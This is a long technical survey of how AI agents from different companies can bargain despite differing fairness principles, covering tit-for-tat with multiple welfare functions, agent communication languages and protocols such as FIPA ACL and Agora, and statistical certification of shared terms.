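In the bargaining Coin Game, suppose the favoured player wants to maximise the total score and the other player wants to limit inequality. The less favoured player takes a private coin to reduce the inequality. The favoured player's rule is that both should always take the shared coin, so it treats this move as defection and punishes it. At worst, each player prevents the other from collecting anything, and both score zero.

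The tit-for-tat agents' scores depend heavily on which player holds which rule. Rows list the rules that one player accepts, and columns list those the other accepts.

| | Total only | Inequality-averse only | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different principles scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The higher score probably comes from pairs in which the less favoured player wants to maximise the total. That player never takes a private coin, so its partner has nothing to punish. In this game, different principles caused serious trouble only when each agent's principle favoured its own side. We should expect the same arrangement between companies' agents if each company picks the principle that suits it.

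In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents don't mistake a different rule for defection, but they have no way to respond to it. Punishment would change nothing because each agent is already making the choice that is worst for the other, with agent 1 choosing B and agent 2 choosing S. An observer who sees these choices every round can't tell whether the agents are following their principles or punishing each other.

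### Holding more than one acceptable rule

Stastny and colleagues changed the tit-for-tat method so that an agent holds a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one function from the set, at random or by preference, and play the strategy that maximises it.
2. If the other player departs from that strategy, check whether its behaviour fits a different welfare function.
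3. If it does, treat this as normative disagreement. Don't punish, but draw again from the set.
4. If it doesn't, treat it as defection and punish as before.

In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no function. In the bargaining Coin Game, making the second player flexible raised the worst score in the table from 0.12 to 0.69.

The random draw helps when two flexible agents start with different rules. If each adopted the other's rule, they would swap rules and still disagree. If each instead picks one of the two rules with equal probability, they have a 50% chance of matching each round, so on average one round fails before they match.

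An agent can also weight its draws towards rules its partner is likely to follow or rules it prefers itself. Suppose agent 1 draws the utilitarian rule 90% of the time while agent 2 draws evenly. They still match half the time, but nine out of ten matches are on B. If agent 2 instead draws the egalitarian rule 90% of the time, they match only 18% of the time and waste between four and five rounds on average.

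### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts either rule ends up following its partner's rule if the partner accepts only one. This is still better than no deal, but it gives builders a reason to make their agents rigid. The table shows average payoffs per round in the concert game once the agents have settled on a rule, with agent 1's payoff listed first.

| | Agent 2 accepts only the egalitarian rule | Agent 2 accepts either rule |
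|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts only the utilitarian rule** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accepts either rule** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each builder does best with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. This is the game of Chicken again, so choosing how flexible to make an agent is itself a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues argue that the risk of deadlock gives builders an incentive to make agents that accept other rules besides the builder's favourite. That is true for a builder who expects to meet rigid agents, but one who expects flexible agents has an incentive to build a rigid one.

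The method also assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards, which it needs to work out what a partner following another rule would do. Companies' agents rarely have this information, and without it the check in step 2 is easy to cheat. In the rescaled example above, if agent 2 can choose how to report its payoffs, it can present its demand for S as a sincere attempt to maximise the total. If an agent excuses every demand that fits some principle under some set of payoffs, it will excuse almost any demand.

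### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

An agent can also compromise without adopting its partner's rule. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would have from the deal the agent considers fair. The other side then gains nothing by holding, or pretending to hold, a self-serving idea of fairness.

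His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gives each agent 12 points and no cooperation gives each 8. Agent 1 thinks 12 each is fair. Agent 2 thinks 11 for agent 1 and 13 for itself is fair. If agent 1 accepted that division, agent 2 would gain a point by holding its view of fairness. But agent 1 can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for agent 2, because agent 2 then gets less than the 12 that agent 1 considers fair. Agent 2 can accept this division too, because agent 1 gets less than the 11 that agent 2 considers fair, and both agents still get more than the 8 they would get without cooperating.

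The agents lose much more in the concert game because their ideas of fairness are further apart. Agent 1 considers (4, 1) fair, so it will accept less than 4 only if agent 2 gets less than 1. Agent 2 considers (2, 2) fair, so it will accept less than 2 only if agent 1 gets less than 2. The best deal that satisfies both is just short of (2, 1). They could get close to this over many rounds by agreeing on B in a third of them, on S in another third, and deliberately earning nothing in the rest. Their combined payoff would average about 3 per round, compared with 5 for B and 4 for S.

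One commenter on the post proposed giving each side exactly what the other thinks it deserves, which here would be (2, 1). Another objected that each agent could then reduce the other's payoff without reducing its own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the more unfair a split a side asks for, the lower its own payoff, even if only slightly.

An agent setting that penalty has to consider the other side's alternatives. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer that gets a lower price only if it buys half as much. This is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller for the other half.

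In a single negotiation, an agent can discourage demands it considers unfair by randomizing whether it accepts them, as a comment on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes. Suppose an agent thinks an even split of 100 points is fair and its partner demands 60. If the agent accepts with a probability just below five in six, the partner expects slightly less than the 50 it would have got from an even split. This requires the agent to be willing to refuse a profitable deal and its partner to know this in advance.

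The numbers 2 and 1 are also a limit in Stastny and colleagues' paper, which considers strategies that form an equilibrium when both agents follow the same rule. When two such strategies with different rules meet, each agent gets at most what it would get under the rule that is worse for it. If agent 1's utilitarian strategy earned more than 2 against an egalitarian partner, agent 1 would gain by using it whenever both were supposed to be egalitarian, so the egalitarian agreement would not be an equilibrium. An agent can exceed this limit only by being flexible enough for others to exploit.

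*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate a failed deal each get at least the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome. In the concert game, that minimum is again 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, stresses that the agents don't need to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before but commit in advance to a less harmful outcome if they fail to agree. However, the result requires each agent to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. Agents that meet over A2A can't inspect each other's internal workings, so they would need some other way to verify this.

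### What language models treat as fair

A language model has no stated welfare function, so researchers have to infer its standard of fairness from its choices. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, play one of four pirates dividing ten items, and compared their answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same divisions.

In one prompt, four pirates divide a treasure. The whole treasure is worth $236 to one pirate, and its own share is worth $73. The share is *proportional* because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, $59. A stricter standard, *envy-freeness*, requires that the pirate doesn't prefer anyone else's share. The division fails this standard if another pirate's share is worth $89 to the first pirate.

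The models were more likely than people to call envy-free divisions fair, and their approval fell more steeply when a division met only a weaker standard. Some people accepted swaps that left them worse off but helped another pirate, while the models almost never did. When three models were asked whether a share was acceptable, their written reasoning was mostly about proportionality or envy. When they could see every share and were asked whether they wanted to swap, it was mainly about their own payoff. A negotiating partner might therefore be able to influence which standard an agent applies by how it words its offers.

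An agent may also use one standard to make proposals and another to judge them. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely produced divisions that minimised inequality, but preferred them when choosing from a list. Two copies of such a model could each reject the kind of offer they make. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

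Bargaining habits also vary between companies and change between versions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Anthropic's models offered 40–50%, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A builder who tunes an agent to a partner's habits will need to test it again after the partner's next update.

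When Affonso had models from different companies each name the share they wanted, average demands were between 32% and 51%, so most pairs of demands would have fitted within the total and many would have left some of it unclaimed. But this game is symmetric, which makes half an obvious answer. The results don't show what the same models would do if one side could gain much more than the other.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests agents on 160 buying and selling tasks, which are closer to real trade. The agents usually reached a deal, but Claude's deals came close to the largest possible joint gain in only 21.2% of tasks, and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. Only about 8% of either model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even, though an efficient deal could count as reasonably even with a split as uneven as about 28 to 72.

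A high rate of agreement doesn't show that agents share an idea of fairness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions because they cared about fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, yet their overall results could still look similar. Equal splits are also weak evidence of a principle of fairness, because agents often use them to avoid working out what each side needs.

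### Whether it helps to state a principle

Agents that disagree about fairness could tell each other which principle they follow and argue about it. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested something close to this in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*. Two agents, running on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, discussed how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent had documents setting out an ethical framework, while the other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate against certain groups. Over three rounds, each agent proposed an allocation and justified it in writing. Each then submitted a final version.

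The agents' answers still differed widely after discussion. When one agent followed the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off, its final allocations met an average of 67% of the worst-off patient's needs, compared with 37% for the agent without a framework. When the Rawlsian agent instead faced a discriminatory agent, its allocations met 59% of those needs and the other agent's met 6%. Chaki and colleagues nevertheless argue that discussion moderates bias and can produce a fairer joint result than either agent would reach alone.

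The agents also followed their assigned principles poorly. Those with a framework that gives extra weight to disadvantaged people met 74% of the worst-off patient's needs, more than the Rawlsian agents did. They also scored higher than the utilitarian agents on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, by 5.54 to 5.17. The experiment doesn't directly test two opposed principles, since only one agent had a framework and neither was bargaining for itself.

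When an agent has something to gain, its stated values may be an even weaker guide to its behavior. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then had them play games. In the final round, with no later moves to consider, every model earned more for itself than its answers predicted.

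Ordinary conversation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) had models play a version of the concert game, with and without messages. The results varied widely by model and language, and in some cases the agents coordinated less when they could talk. By the end of repeated play in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 almost always matched its partner's choice, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to. None of these models is current, and the agents weren't asked to discuss principles in either experiment.

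Another reason for caution is that stating a principle neither binds an agent nor proves that it holds that principle. In the concert game, agent 1 gains if agent 2 believes that agent 1 will accept only the largest total, so agent 1 has a reason to say this whether or not it is true. Agent 1 is more believable if it says that it follows the egalitarian rule, because that rule gives it 2 fewer points.

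Two agents that are each willing to accept several rules can save time by listing them and choosing one that appears on both lists. But if one agent lists its rules first, a rigid partner learns that it doesn't need to give way.

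## Choosing a message format or agreeing on a protocol

A company whose agent will bargain with unfamiliar agents can let it write free text, restrict it to a fixed schema of offers and acceptances, or have it agree on a protocol with each partner before negotiating. The choice affects which misunderstandings can occur and how much work it takes to prevent them.

Researchers faced a similar choice in the 1990s when they designed the first general-purpose languages for software agents. They standardised a small set of message types, then argued for years about how to define them. The argument still matters because it concerns what an agent commits itself to when it writes "accept".

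### KQML and FIPA ACL

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first of these languages to spread beyond a single project. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes its design and early experiments with it. Each message has content and a type, such as "ask-if" for a question or "tell" for a statement. KQML doesn't fix the language of the content, as *CoordX Types* (2026) points out, so two agents could agree on what "tell" means and still be unable to read the statement itself. KQML also split into dialects.

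The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body made up of companies and universities, defined 22 message types for its language, FIPA ACL, in its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002). Several seem well suited to bargaining, including a call for proposals, a proposal, an acceptance and a rejection, but compliant agents had to support only "not-understood".

KQML and FIPA's agent communication language both came to define messages by the sender's state of mind. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defines KQML messages so that an agent may "tell" another agent something only if the sender believes it and knows that the other agent wants to know. FIPA's definitions also refer to beliefs and intentions.

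### What an outsider cannot check

These definitions have a practical flaw, which Wooldridge (1999) describes as a problem of conformance testing in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. Given an agent's program and a language with defined meanings, a tester must determine whether the program respects those meanings whenever it uses the language. Checking the format is trivial. But to check the meaning of "tell", the tester must find out whether the program believed what it sent, and nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program.

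Suppose a supplier's agent tells a restaurant's agent, "I can't go below $60 a case." Under KQML's definition, the message is improper if the supplier's agent doesn't believe it, but the restaurant's agent can't check that because it sees only the message.

Wooldridge's 1999 solution was to say that a program knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the system that the program can't distinguish from the current one. A tester can then try to prove from the code that the program sends "inform" only when it knows the content. In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, Wooldridge (2000) looks for definitions that would let an independent observer judge whether an agent conforms. The 1999 method needs the agents' code, which a company bargaining with a stranger's agent doesn't have. Language models add another difficulty, because even their developers have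 no reliable way to list what a model believes.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A debtor makes a commitment to a creditor within a context, which is the group where the commitment applies. An agent that sends "inform" commits itself to the content being true, and one that sends "promise" commits itself to making the content true. Convention determines what a message commits the sender to, regardless of the sender's intention. In Singh's example, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid even if the person didn't mean to bid.

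This approach doesn't make every claim checkable. The supplier that says it can't go below $60 is now publicly committed to the truth of that statement, but its real limit is still private. Singh accepts that agents in an open system usually can't tell whether another agent is sincere. Offers and acceptances are easier to check because they concern deliveries and payments, which leave records.

### Two definitions of "accept"

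Suppose the supplier proposes to deliver ten cases on Friday for $600, and the restaurant accepts. Under FIPA's definition, the restaurant has informed the supplier that it intends the supplier to make the delivery. The acceptance is correct if the restaurant has that intention when sending it. If the restaurant changes its mind an hour later, it can send "cancel", which only informs the supplier that the restaurant no longer has that intention, and neither message's definition includes any obligation on the restaurant.

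Under FIPA's formal rule, the sender also must not believe the receiver already has a view on whether the sender has this intention. An agent that repeats its acceptance to make sure would therefore break the rule if it believed the first message had arrived. This is awkward for negotiators, who may need to repeat terms to confirm them.

Singh's list of message types doesn't include "accept", but his approach suggests defining it by what each side owes afterward. After the acceptance, the supplier owes the restaurant ten cases by Friday, and the restaurant owes the supplier $600 on delivery.

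| | "Accept" as an intention | "Accept" as a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What the restaurant has done | Reported that it intends the supplier to deliver | Taken on a debt of $600, due on delivery |
| If it then refuses the delivery | The acceptance may still have been correct when sent | It has broken a commitment |
| Who can check | Only someone with access to the restaurant's intentions | Anyone with the messages and the delivery and payment records |
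| What a "case" is | Undefined | Undefined |

Neither definition settles how many bottles the restaurant will get, because both define the message type rather than its content.

Fixed message types also tend to be too general. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, argue that a standard meaning is rarely adequate for a particular application, so developers add undocumented ones. They recommend that each application define its own message types in terms of commitments. Many recent approaches also define messages by publicly observable commitments, according to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026).

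The builders of a language-model agent have to define "accept" outside the model. They have to decide in advance whether a phrase like "that works for us" creates an obligation or whether only a separate, formal acceptance does.

### What each choice fixes

| | Free text | Fixed schema | Protocol agreed on meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | Little beyond delivery of the messages | Message types, fields and units, and the effect of an acceptance if the builders define it | Whatever the agents write into it |
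| Leaves open | What the words mean and which ones commit the sender | Any term that has no field, and how each agent fills in the fields | Whether both agents read the protocol the same way |
| Costs | A model call to write or read each message, plus any clarifying questions | Work by the builders to agree on the schema and keep it up to date | A negotiation about the rules, then code to apply them |
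| Suits | One-off deals and unusual terms | Frequent trade in standard goods | Repeated dealings between agents with no common schema |

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of format as a trilemma. A good format should be able to express many kinds of message, cost little to run and be easy to adopt, but no existing format does all three. For example, a standard for exchanging banking data is easy to adopt because it covers only a few well-known concepts, but it can't be used for anything else. Natural language can express almost anything, but it is ambiguous and needs an expensive model to process it.

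Agents can also combine formats in one negotiation. They might use free text to discover that the supplier is out of one ingredient and could send another, then use a schema for the price and quantity.

### The misread offer, rewritten

In the opening example, agent 1 offered to take all of good A and leave all of good B to agent 2. It wrote "A 100/0, B 0/100", and agent 2 read the shares the other way round. A structured version could look like this:

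```
{
  "type": "binding_offer",
  "offer_id": "7",
  "from": "agent_1",
  "to": "agent_2",
  "allocation": {
    "agent_1": {"units_of_A": 100, "units_of_B": 0},
    "agent_2": {"units_of_A": 0, "units_of_B": 100}
  },
  "expires": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z",
  "if_accepted": "each agent may claim only the units under its name"
}
```

Each quantity now belongs to a named agent, so the order of the numbers no longer matters. The "share to sender" field that Albayaydh and Zhao proposed also removes the original ambiguity, but its meaning depends on who sends the message. If agent 2 copies the numbers into a counteroffer, or a third agent forwards them, the receiver may assign the shares to the wrong agents. Naming the agents avoids this problem. Listing both shares is redundant, but it lets the receiver reject an offer in which the units of a good don't add up to 100.

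The last two fields specify how long the offer stands and what accepting it does. An acceptance that quotes offer 7 is also hard to mistake for acceptance of an earlier proposal.

The same method works for the restaurant if the schema's author chooses the right unit. A field called "cases" with the value 10 would pass every format check, but one agent would read it as 60 bottles and the other as 120. A field called "bottles" with the value 120 would avoid this ambiguity. The author has to know that cases come in different sizes, though, because a schema prevents only the misreadings that somebody anticipated.

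### LLM-X, a fixed schema in operation

In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built an exchange for personal agents around a fixed schema. One agent sends a call for proposals, the others reply with offers, and the first agent accepts or rejects them. A gateway checks each message against the schema before delivering it. A second schema covers two agents that take turns making offers. It has fields for the proposed terms, the period in which the offer is valid and the conditions for accepting it.

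The exchange ran reliably in tests with up to 12 agents, including one 12-hour run. In the short runs under the loosest acceptance policy, average delays rose from 1–3 milliseconds with five agents to 5–7 milliseconds with 12. No round under that policy ended with an explicit acceptance. The agents were scripted Python programs, not language models, and the researchers measured delays and message counts rather than the quality of the deals. The results show that checking the format of every message takes little time, but they provide no evidence about whether language models would understand the fields the same way.

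### Agora: agreeing on a protocol in conversation

When no common schema exists, language-model agents can write one themselves. Marro and colleagues designed Agora for this purpose. In their main example, a tour company's agent, running on Llama 3 405B, needs forecasts from a weather service's agent, running on GPT-4o. The process works as follows:

1. The tour agent asks for a forecast in plain English, and the weather agent replies in plain English. Both use their language models.
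2. Once such requests become frequent, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol.
3. If not, they negotiate one in English. The tour agent proposes that requests contain a date and a location, and that replies contain a temperature, an amount of precipitation and a weather condition. The weather agent adds the date format, the units (degrees Celsius and millimetres) and four permitted conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy.
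4. They write the result down as a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to follow the protocol.
5. They identify the document by its *hash*, a short string that a program computes from the text. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
6. Later requests contain the hash, a list of places to download the document, and the data in the agreed format.
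7. An agent that receives a request looks up the hash. If it has code for that protocol, the code handles the request without a language model. If it doesn't have the document, it downloads a copy, checks that the hash matches and lets its model work out a reply. It can also reject the protocol.
8. If an agent often uses a protocol, its model writes code for it. If the code fails, the agents go back to plain English.

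Negotiating the weather protocol and writing the code cost $0.043, and one exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the protocol paid for itself by the third use. Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 services such as taxis and restaurants. The network cost $7.67 to run with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. Negotiating protocols accounted for only 6% of the Agora total, checking whether existing documents suited a task for 22%, and writing code for 17%. Most of the rest went on conversations in English.

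The dollar amounts are mostly outdated because the models date from 2024, but the pattern is still useful to people building agents. A restaurant that orders every week can recover the cost of agreeing on a protocol, while a buyer who orders once probably can't, unless a misunderstanding would be expensive.

Agora has not had a comparable test in bargaining. The tour agent and the weather agent both benefited from a clear protocol, and its details favoured neither. A bargaining protocol, however, contains rules that can favour one side, such as which agent makes the last offer before the deadline. The 100-agent network sometimes had several similar protocol documents for one task, and the sender chose which to use. In a negotiation, the sender could pick the rules that suit it, so the agents may also have to bargain over which protocol to use.

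### The same text, read differently

A matching hash is strong evidence that both agents hold the same text, but it doesn't show that they interpret it the same way.

The weather document shows how this can happen. It defines "temperature" as the predicted temperature for the day in degrees Celsius, but doesn't specify whether that means the day's high or its average. One service's code could return 22 and another's 17 for the same forecast. Both services would have the right document and hash, and both replies would be valid. Marro and colleagues note that if the weather agent goes offline, the tour agent can use the same document with a new service. This is convenient, but a different reading is likely to appear at that point because the new service took no part in the original conversation.

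*LLM-X* describes its "Medium" policy inconsistently. In one section, a "Low" agent accepts the first valid offer, and a "Medium" agent waits for several offers. In a later section, the "Medium" agent accepts the first valid response. Two programmers working from the same paper could therefore build agents that behave differently under the same setting.

Code written from a protocol document can also hide a misreading of it. An agent that reads each message with a language model may notice that a value looks odd, but code that wrongly treats a number as a daily high will repeat the error every time.

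Agora uses an old hash function, SHA-1. Since 2017, researchers have known how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest partner that writes the protocol could try to prepare two versions with different terms but the same hash, so negotiators should use a newer function.

*CBCL* (2026) describes a stricter way for agents to extend their language. Agents propose, query and adopt new dialects through ordinary protocol messages, as Agora's agents do with documents, but they define the dialects in a restricted formal language. A program can always determine whether a message belongs to that language. This removes ambiguity about a message's form, but a formally correct definition can still contain a word with more than one meaning, such as "case".

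### A protocol layer for negotiating meaning

Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose building agreement on meaning into the network. They point out that a FIPA message could name its vocabulary, but agents that didn't share that vocabulary had no way to reconcile their differences. Their design adds two layers above the web's existing protocols. One standardises message types such as "propose" and "accept", and the other, the semantic layer, handles meaning.

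Before two agents start on a task, their semantic layers perform a handshake. One lists the schemas it supports, the other picks one that both support, and that schema stays fixed for the session. The receiving layer then checks each message against the schema. For example, if a request for a flight to "New York" doesn't identify an airport, the layer sends back a request for the airport instead of leaving the model to infer it.

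Fleming and colleagues say that no current protocol offers this. Agora already lets agents compare lists of supported protocols and negotiate new ones, but it has no separate layer that checks each message for ambiguity. Agora's method is safer in one respect, because the handshake that Fleming and colleagues describe identifies a schema by its name and version number, and two agents could have different files under the same name.

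In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers tested the checking step with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. One dataset contained general-knowledge questions, some with several valid readings, and the other contained flight requests, some of which didn't name an airline. The model either guessed, decided for itself whether to ask a question, or checked the request against a schema and asked about any ambiguous or missing field.

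| Correct answers to ambiguous requests | Guessing | Asking freely | Checking against a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flights, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

Fleming and colleagues emphasise that the schema improved on guessing by 13 to 72 percentage points. But a builder can simply let an agent ask questions, and the schema improved on that by only 5 to 13 points on ambiguous requests. It was also cheaper for flight requests, because the schema check took one model call per ambiguous request and free questioning took about three.

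The researchers then repeated the test with Claude but removed the list of possible meanings from the schema. On flights, accuracy on ambiguous requests stayed at 72%, because a model can detect that a request is missing an airline without having a list of airlines. On a sample of the general questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. So when a request looked complete but had several possible meanings, the schema helped mainly because someone had already listed those meanings.

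The misread offer, "A 100/0, B 0/100", is a problem of this kind. It has no missing values, so a check for omissions would pass it. A schema would catch the problem only if its author had considered whose share comes first, and such an author would already have named the shares.

The test also made asking clarifying questions look easier than it would be in a negotiation, because a program answered every question correctly. A supplier that profits from confusion about the size of a case has a reason to answer vaguely. Each result comes from a single run, and the flight data covered only one booking service.

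### What the current standards say about meaning

The April 2026 survey by Yuan and colleagues found that most agent protocols handle delivery and format fairly well but offer little support for meaning. Only Agora and the lesser-known PXP got full marks for clarifying questions, shared context and verification.

The ratings describe what the specifications provide for, not how well agents understand each other in practice. Agora's ratings look generous. Yuan and colleagues say that its protocol documents state a task's purpose and what counts as success, but the weather document that Marro and colleagues published contains only a description, the fields and an example.

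The survey is also inconsistent about A2A. Its table gives A2A full marks for clarification, but according to an earlier passage, neither A2A nor MCP specifies how agents should negotiate meaning when a message is ambiguous. Both statements are defensible, because A2A lets an agent ask a question but has no rule about when it should.

When a protocol doesn't define what messages mean, developers do so in prompts, adapters and other code around the agent. Yuan and colleagues call this a form of technical debt, since each workaround is hard to maintain and may not be compatible with anyone else's. The other side's definition of "accept" may therefore exist only in a prompt that the negotiator can't see.

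As of late 2026, neither MCP nor A2A defines an offer or an acceptance. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design published in October, uses A2A to carry negotiations but notes that the A2A specification doesn't define negotiation or conflict resolution.

A bargaining extension to A2A could fill this gap by defining "accept" in terms of commitments. However, an agent's declared support for an extension shows only that its builder has adopted the text. The builder has to test the agent to find out whether it uses the terms in the same way.

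## Testing shared meaning before bargaining starts

Two agents can find out whether they use a word the same way by applying it to the same examples and comparing their answers. Neither has to see the other's code, model or instructions, so companies that don't trust each other can still run the test.

### Earlier ways to settle what words mean

Before language models, researchers often had agents settle meanings by exchanging definitions. Burato, Cristani and Viganò treat this as a bargaining game in *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (2011). In their example, Alice thinks a vehicle can have six wheels and can have a tow bar instead of a motor. Bob's definition allows at most four wheels and doesn't include tow bars. Each agent has one "stubborn" definition, which is its final offer, and several "flexible" ones that it would also accept. They make proposals until they agree on a definition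 or run out of acceptable ones.

Agents for a restaurant and a supplier could negotiate the meaning of "delivered on time" this way. The restaurant might want it to mean that the food reaches the kitchen by noon, settle for the van reaching the loading bay by noon, and refuse to count a van that has only left the depot. But the agents would have to understand the words in these definitions the same way, and "reaches the loading bay" could mean that the van pulls in or that somebody signs for the goods.

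*Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) shows that agents can also learn a partner's words without any shared language. In its example, an English-speaking customer and an Italian-speaking waiter both know the rules for ordering drinks. One rule is that the customer names a size only after the waiter asks for one. If the waiter asks what the customer wants to drink and hears "beer", he can rule out *piccola* (small) as a translation. Each agent raises its confidence in translations that the rules allow and lowers it for those they forbid.

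Learning to translate a partner's words takes a lot of practice. In simulations with ten words, agents using the better of two methods needed between 33 and 139 conversations to score 0.8 out of 1 for the accuracy and completeness of their translations. They learned faster when the task had more rules. Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest a training phase before the real interactions. They also assume that the partner obeys the rules and never abandons an unfinished task, whereas a negotiator may leave at any time.

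### Certifying a term

Schoenegger and colleagues test a word before the agents rely on it. They borrow the idea of "stimulus meaning" from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and treat a word's meaning for an agent as the pattern of cases to which the agent does and doesn't apply it. For "delivered on time", their procedure would work like this:

1. The testers collect and number delivery records that both agents can examine. In one record, an order is due by noon, the van reaches the loading bay at 11:55 and the kitchen signs for the food at 12:10.
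2. Each agent judges whether the term applies to each record, answering yes, no or neutral.
3. The testers enter every answer in a public ledger that nobody can alter, so an outsider can repeat the calculations.
4. They take the cases in which both agents gave a definite answer and count how often one said yes and the other no.
5. They calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If it is no higher than a chosen threshold, and both agents gave definite answers often enough, they certify the term.
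6. When a decision depends on agreement, the agents reason only with certified terms. They can still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages.

The upper limit allows for the luck of the sample. If the agents contradict each other in c of k cases, and p is c/k, the limit is

u = (p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the Wilson bound. The paper's main theorem states that a certified term's true disagreement rate is at or below the threshold, with at least the chosen level of confidence. Two agents that judge the same facts with that term should therefore reach different conclusions no more often than the threshold allows.

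The theorem's guarantee is slightly too strong because the Wilson bound is an approximation. If the agents never disagree, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), and 52 cases are enough to certify a term at a 5% threshold. But a pair with a true disagreement rate of 5% would get through 52 cases without a contradiction 6.9% of the time, more than the 5% risk the theorem allows. An exact calculation shows that 59 cases are needed.

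A certificate can go out of date when a company updates its model or rewrites its prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore periodically retest certified terms on fresh cases and drop any that fail. To restore a dropped term, they have the agent whose answers about it were less definite adopt the other's usage, then test both again. They describe this last step as a sketch.

### What 300 agreements show

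Suppose the two agents agree on all 300 delivery records in a test. If their true disagreement rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no disagreements, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. A single disagreement among the 300 records would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

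This holds only if the 300 cases are a random sample of the deliveries the contract will cover. Most of those deliveries will be easy to classify. If the van arrives an hour early or a day late, any sensible definition of "on time" gives the same answer. The agents are more likely to argue about a delivery where half the order arrives by noon and the rest at two o'clock.

If 2% of deliveries come in parts like this, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If the agents agree on all six, the testers can be 95% confident only that the agents disagree about fewer than 39% of part-deliveries. To bring that limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 part-deliveries, which they could pick out deliberately or find by working through about 15,000 ordinary records.

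A rarer problem may not appear in the sample. Suppose the agents disagree about every delivery on a public holiday, and one delivery in 200 falls on a holiday. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no holiday deliveries. The certificate would still be correct, because the overall disagreement rate of 0.5% is below 1%, but it would be useless for holiday deliveries.

Most contracts also contain several terms, and the theorem covers them one at a time. If the agents disagree on each of ten terms in up to 1% of cases, they could disagree on at least one in up to 10% of cases. Ten tests that each carry a 5% risk of error also have up to a 50% chance of at least one error. To keep the combined risk at 5%, the testers would need 528 clean cases for each term instead of 299.

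Certifying individual words doesn't certify the phrases they form. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but differ on "high-risk". Testers should therefore test the contract's exact wording, in the kind of contract where it will appear.

### The experiments

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 cases to test the words and then 600 to measure disagreement. They set the threshold at 5% and added random errors to the agents' answers.

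| How the agents' meanings differed | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words | Words certified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| On some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| At random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

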